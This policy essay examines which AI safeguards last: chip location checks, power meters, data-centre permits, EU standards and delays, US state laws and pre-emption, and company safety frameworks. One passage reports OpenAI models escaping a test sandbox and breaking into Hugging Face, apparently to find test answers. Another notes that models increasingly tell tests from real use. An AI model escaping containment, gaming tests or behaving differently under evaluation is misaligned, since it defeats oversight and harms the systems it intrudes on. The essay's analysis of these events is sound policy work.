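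Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation, and that a chip in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The checks that CSET favours do not need real-time tracking, since an occasional signal can reveal that a chip has left the region, but a chip's location does not show who is using it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes more generally that people will find a way round any single point of control. That is a good reason to combine location checks with rules for cloud companies, but the checks are still worth keeping because they make smuggling more expensive.

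### The parts of a data centre that outlast its chips

Designers start afresh with each generation of chips, so advocates of a safeguard in the chip have to persuade them again every year or two. The data centre's building, by contrast, can stand for decades, and the large transformers that connect it to the grid commonly last 30 to 40 years. Petrie and Aarne note that companies plan to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be developing AI in them long afterwards.

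Electricity meters could serve as a safeguard by helping inspectors check how many chips a company is running. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full power, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. If a company declares 20,000 H100s, its site should use no more than about 28 megawatts. A reading of 50 megawatts would suggest that the site has thousands more chips than declared, or is using the power for something else that needs explaining. The method works best for large discrepancies. A thousand hidden chips in a 100-megawatt site would raise its power use by about 1.4%, and extra cooling in a hot week could do the same. A meter also can't show what the chips are computing, which protects the owner's secrets but limits what an inspector can learn.

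The standards for the slots and connectors that link a chip to the rest of a server also last. Manufacturers have kept new versions of the common PCI Express slot compatible with old ones since 2003, for the same reason that railway builders copy the gauge of the lines they join. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor could use such a slot or replace the component that connects a chip to the network. If server makers agreed to leave room for a guarantee processor, a government could add it later without waiting for a new generation of chips.

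Governments could also put conditions on planning permission or grid connections. A permit might require a sealed meter, a register of the chips on site, and unannounced inspections. Like building codes, these conditions would mostly apply to new sites, but data centre capacity is growing much faster than housing. If it grew by 25% a year, sites built under the conditions would make up about 74% of the total after six years, even if no old site closed.

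Suppose the government then stopped adding the conditions to new permits, and growth slowed to 3% a year. If the old permits stayed in force, about 55% of capacity would still be in sites with the conditions ten years later. A rule for chips would cover almost none of them after four years. A government that introduced such permits during a building boom could therefore protect most sites for a long time, although a later government could stop reading the meters without changing any permits.

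## Safeguards in AI standards, laws and company commitments

A permit binds a data centre's owner for as long as it is in force. Most rules about what AI developers do inside data centres have been much easier to change. Between January 2025 and June 2026, an American president revoked one set, the European Union postponed another, and leading developers loosened their own promises. California's law on the most advanced models has held so far. OpenAI lobbied against that law in 2025 and has since asked the state to make it stricter.

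### How a standard could hold a safeguard in place

A technical standard is a published description of how to make, test or manage something. Companies can usually ignore one unless a law, a customer, an insurer or a court gives them a reason to follow it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives companies a legal reason to follow standards. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume it has met the matching duty unless they can show otherwise. Without the standard, the company has to demonstrate compliance itself. For some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, following the standards in full also lets the company assess itself instead of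 hiring an outside assessor.

A standard can last after the law behind it is repealed if customers still demand it. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year to keep a safety certificate, and hospitals that insist on the certificate bring in $400,000 a year in profit. If parliament repeals the law, dropping the certificate would still cost the company $340,000 a year, so it has a financial reason to keep the certificate for as long as the hospitals ask for it.

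A hospital today would most likely ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks that a company has an AI policy, assesses its risks, gives named people responsibility and fixes the problems it finds. Anthropic and several large cloud companies are certified. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Certification also gives no presumption of conformity under EU law, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

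Governments are large customers too, but they can use their buying power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

Insurers could reward AI safeguards much as they reward places that enforce their building codes. So far, many have tried to avoid AI instead. Verisk, the company that grades building departments, has written standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. Their caution is reasonable, because one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. If 1,000 clients each have a separate 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer can expect about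 ten claims and plan for them. If they all use the same model, it faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. A few newer companies, such as AIUC, sell cover for AI systems that pass an audit. This arrangement is the most likely to lead insurers to defend safeguards.

Liability for harm may survive a repeal of AI rules. A new EU product liability law, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. But the EU has postponed many of the mandatory rules for AI, so for now that presumption will help fewer people. The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

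### Europe's missing standards

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers companies' quality management. The others are still in development.

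The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of them to December 2027. AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has until August 2028 instead of August 2027. The EU gave the law final approval on 29 June, five weeks before the old deadline (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It officially gave the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

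The postponement also widens an exemption. Under the Act's grandfathering clause, a high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, unless the system is meant for public authorities. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 will therefore be exempt from rules it would have had to meet under the original date. The exemption matters less than it did for buildings, since software companies redesign their products often, but it gives a company a reason to leave an old design unchanged.

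Critics of the Act were also unhappy with the delay. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only postponed the problem. If that is right, the same argument will come back before December 2027, when companies that have not yet spent money on compliance will again have little to lose from another delay.

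Other parts of the Act survived. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, began that August. The June law also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A ban on a particular use needs no technical standard, so nobody could ask to postpone it until a standard was ready.

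### The order that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Congress had not voted on the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

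The order was very easy to reverse. A president could end it with a signature, and it had asked developers to report on tests that most of them already ran. The Commerce Department had proposed a regular reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. No company had bought equipment or reorganised its business to comply, so none stood to lose money when the order ended.

Two things connected with the order lasted longer. The AI testing institute that the Biden administration set up kept working under a new name, CAISI. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's instructions to federal agencies on using AI, but the new version still required testing before an agency used AI for decisions with serious effects on people. Both had staff and a purpose that the new administration found useful. The institute now depends largely on companies agreeing to cooperate.

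### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53 replaced a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It leaves out earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and for audits by outside firms, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight (2025)). It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophes.

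New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and repeal is easiest before then.

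States have also delayed their AI laws. California put off its AI Transparency Act, which had been due to start in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending was due to start in February 2026, but the state moved the start to June.

Congress could undo all these laws at once by overriding them, which lawyers call pre-emption. It has tried repeatedly:

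- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected to putting the measure in the annual defence bill, which then passed without it. Trump responded in December with an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
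- In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that this did too little.
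- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of these has become law. By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

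Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws have had to offer more with each attempt. In 2025 they offered the states little in return, while the latest draft would give the federal government a power over new models that no state has. State officials helped bring this about, and they are reliable defenders of state laws because they want to keep their own authority, whatever they think of AI. They would still lose if a bill replaced strong state laws with a weaker federal one, and three years is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

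Courts are the other threat to state laws. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, and the same arguments could be used against later transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries and did not sue. An appeals court was expected to rule by the end of 2026 (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). In April xAI also sued to block Colorado's law (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). A ruling for xAI on free speech could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act without any legislature voting to change them.

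### The break-in that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

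SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the sandbox escape. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state's emergency office and need not be made public. Less than a year before the escape, legislators had misjudged what kind of accident was likely.

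In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). States have long-standing public nuisance law, which they have used against polluters and opioid makers. The claim therefore doesn't depend on SB 53 and might survive a federal ban on state AI laws.

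But a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. A duty to report such incidents would have given the state much of what it was seeking without a court case.

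### Promises companies can rewrite

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. Most list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before it develops or releases such a model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The three best-known frameworks have each become stricter in some ways and looser in others.

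| Company | Tightened | Loosened | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first version 2023) | In 2026, added regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some | In February 2026, dropped its promise to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind its models | Stopping alone would help little if less careful rivals carried on |
| OpenAI (2023) | In 2025, set out more clearly what safeguards a high-risk model needs | In April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them | Usage rules suit persuasion better, and the risk changes once a rival has released such a model |
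| Google DeepMind (2024) | In 2025, added harmful manipulation and models that resist being shut down | In February 2025, made some measures depend on whether other developers adopt them | A safeguard does much less good if only one company has it |

Frameworks still affect what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model, Astra, had crossed its most serious threshold for hacking ability, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. But according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

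SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Before the law took effect in January, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now it could lead to fines. However, the law lets a developer change its framework, and even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

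All three companies mention their competitors. They could agree among themselves to hold back, but competition law makes this risky. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Whether or not the claim succeeds, it will make companies warier of joint promises. A law that binds every developer would remove both the competitive pressure and the legal risk, so a company that has already paid for safeguards has a reason to want one.

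### Who has defended the rules

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. It said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, although the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

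Like the large refiners of 1982, OpenAI is already paying for what it wants the law to require of others. It may also have wanted to look responsible just after an embarrassing failure. In a letter to Newsom a year earlier, it had warned that small companies could not absorb the cost of such rules. SB 53 requires only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so small companies are unlikely to face that cost unless the state lowers the threshold.

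Anthropic supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and its chief executive opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. By then the company had been using its own framework for almost two years, so a law requiring something similar of its rivals placed little extra burden on it. Investors and executives who want lighter rules, including OpenAI's president, have put more than $100 million into a political fund.

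It is unclear whether any insurer or auditor has fought a rollback of AI rules the way refrigerant distributors fought the Environmental Protection Agency's rollback. Few have had much to lose from one so far. California dropped the proposal for outside audits, so SB 53 created no auditing business that would suffer from its repeal. In Europe, the firms that assess high-risk systems would earn more if the duties took effect on schedule, and any that hired staff for 2026 are now paying them before the work has started. Requiring independent audits could therefore both check developers and create an industry with a financial interest in keeping the checks. Creating such an industry brings the same risk of rent seeking as the refrigerant rules.

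### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can last and still do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a game in which one company, the creator, builds a general-purpose model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a use such as medicine. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The creator decides how much to spend on making the model safe, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra step of safety costs more than the last.

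Suppose two companies equally split revenue of $100 million times their product's final safety level, and raising safety by some amount costs a company $100 million times the square of that amount. Without a rule, each company raises safety by 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level reaches 0.50, and each company keeps $18.75 million after costs.

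Now the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist. The creator can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist has to make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist pays $24 million to reach 0.49 and keeps about $0.5 million, which is still better than leaving with nothing. The creator keeps $24.5 million. The law has lowered safety from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 cannot lower it.

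Laufer and colleagues prove that some such weak rule exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs rise in this way. They also prove that the right rules on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the creator has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company keeps $25 million. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because once the creator had reached 0.50, the specialist could add only 0.25 and keep $31.25 million. That would leave the creator with $12.5 million, less than it earned with no rule. Each company gains from a law that stops the other from doing less safety work, which may explain some of the industry's requests for regulation.

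The model simplifies safety to one number that a regulator can measure, and it assumes that companies always obey because the penalties are severe. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the victims are strangers. In the model, the specialist can add safety but never remove it, whereas users can strip the refusals from a real open-weight model. The theorems cover only one creator and one specialist, although the paper's simulation with three specialists found the same effect in two of them.

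Even so, the paper's model is useful for judging which half of a law would be less harmful to give up. In its example, regulating the creator alone improved safety slightly in every use. Europe gave up the less harmful half when it postponed the duties on companies that sell high-risk systems but kept those on the makers of general-purpose models. The American drafts would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use them. This would risk giving up the more harmful half to lose, unless the federal duties on developers were strict enough to replace what the states had lost.

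### The case for keeping AI rules easy to change

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve faster than researchers can measure their risks. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The first risk applies directly to lasting safeguards, since they are meant to be entrenched.

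The threshold of 10^26 calculations in Biden's order and SB 53 shows how quickly a detail can become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, matching a model that needed 10^26 calculations in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^24 three years later. That is below both the American threshold and the 10^25 that the EU uses to decide which general-purpose models get the strictest duties. Required tests can become outdated as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous model might later pass a test that worked when a legislature adopted it.

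The Hugging Face break-in also supports flexibility, because California could not close the gap in its reporting rule if it could not amend the law. It is hard to justify democratically why legislators in 2025, who knew little about the AI systems of 2035, should bind people who will know much more.

When rules are easy to change, the people paying attention benefit most, and most of the quick changes so far have loosened the rules. A government can fix an outdated threshold in a few months, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people downloaded while no rule was in force. This is a reason to make the basic obligation hard to remove and the technical detail easy to replace.

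### A fixed duty with changeable details

Since 1985, European product law has broadly left the legislature to set the goals and standards bodies to write and revise the details. For toys and lifts, a delay in revising a standard does little harm because an older one exists. AI had no older standard, and when the new standards were late, the EU postponed the legal duty as well.

Lawmakers can guard against this by deciding in advance what happens if the standard isn't ready. The duty could still begin on its fixed date in general terms, with a temporary official specification filling in for the standard. The AI Act already lets the Commission write such specifications. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead relied on a code of practice, which outside experts drafted in less than a year. The first harmonised standard took more than three years. Companies that follow the code aren't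 legally presumed to comply with the Act, so they gain less than they would from following a harmonised standard, but the code gave them some detail about their duties when those duties began.

SB 53 instead lets each developer write the details of its own framework. This keeps the rules close to current practice, and the companies know their models best, but it also lets a company under pressure from competitors weaken its own rules. A legislature could keep the flexibility and limit this risk by setting a minimum standard for every framework and requiring a few months' public notice before a developer weakens its own. SB 53 does require a state department to review the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to act on the department's advice.

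Under the Montreal Protocol, the existing schedule stays in place when the parties disagree, and a similar rule would suit AI. An AI law could keep an old testing standard in force until a better one replaces it, and let regulators tighten standards faster than they can loosen them.

An agency that can update the details can also gut them. The Environmental Protection Agency came close to doing this with its limits on supermarket refrigerants, but it could not change the cap that Congress had set. For AI, the equivalent might be a short list of duties that only a legislature can remove, such as testing for catastrophic abilities before release, reporting serious incidents both during and after development, and giving independent auditors access. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would be a weaker guarantee, because an official who never used it would not be breaking any rule.

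A legislature should also have to review those duties every few years. A review date is safer than an expiry date because the duties stay in force if nobody acts.
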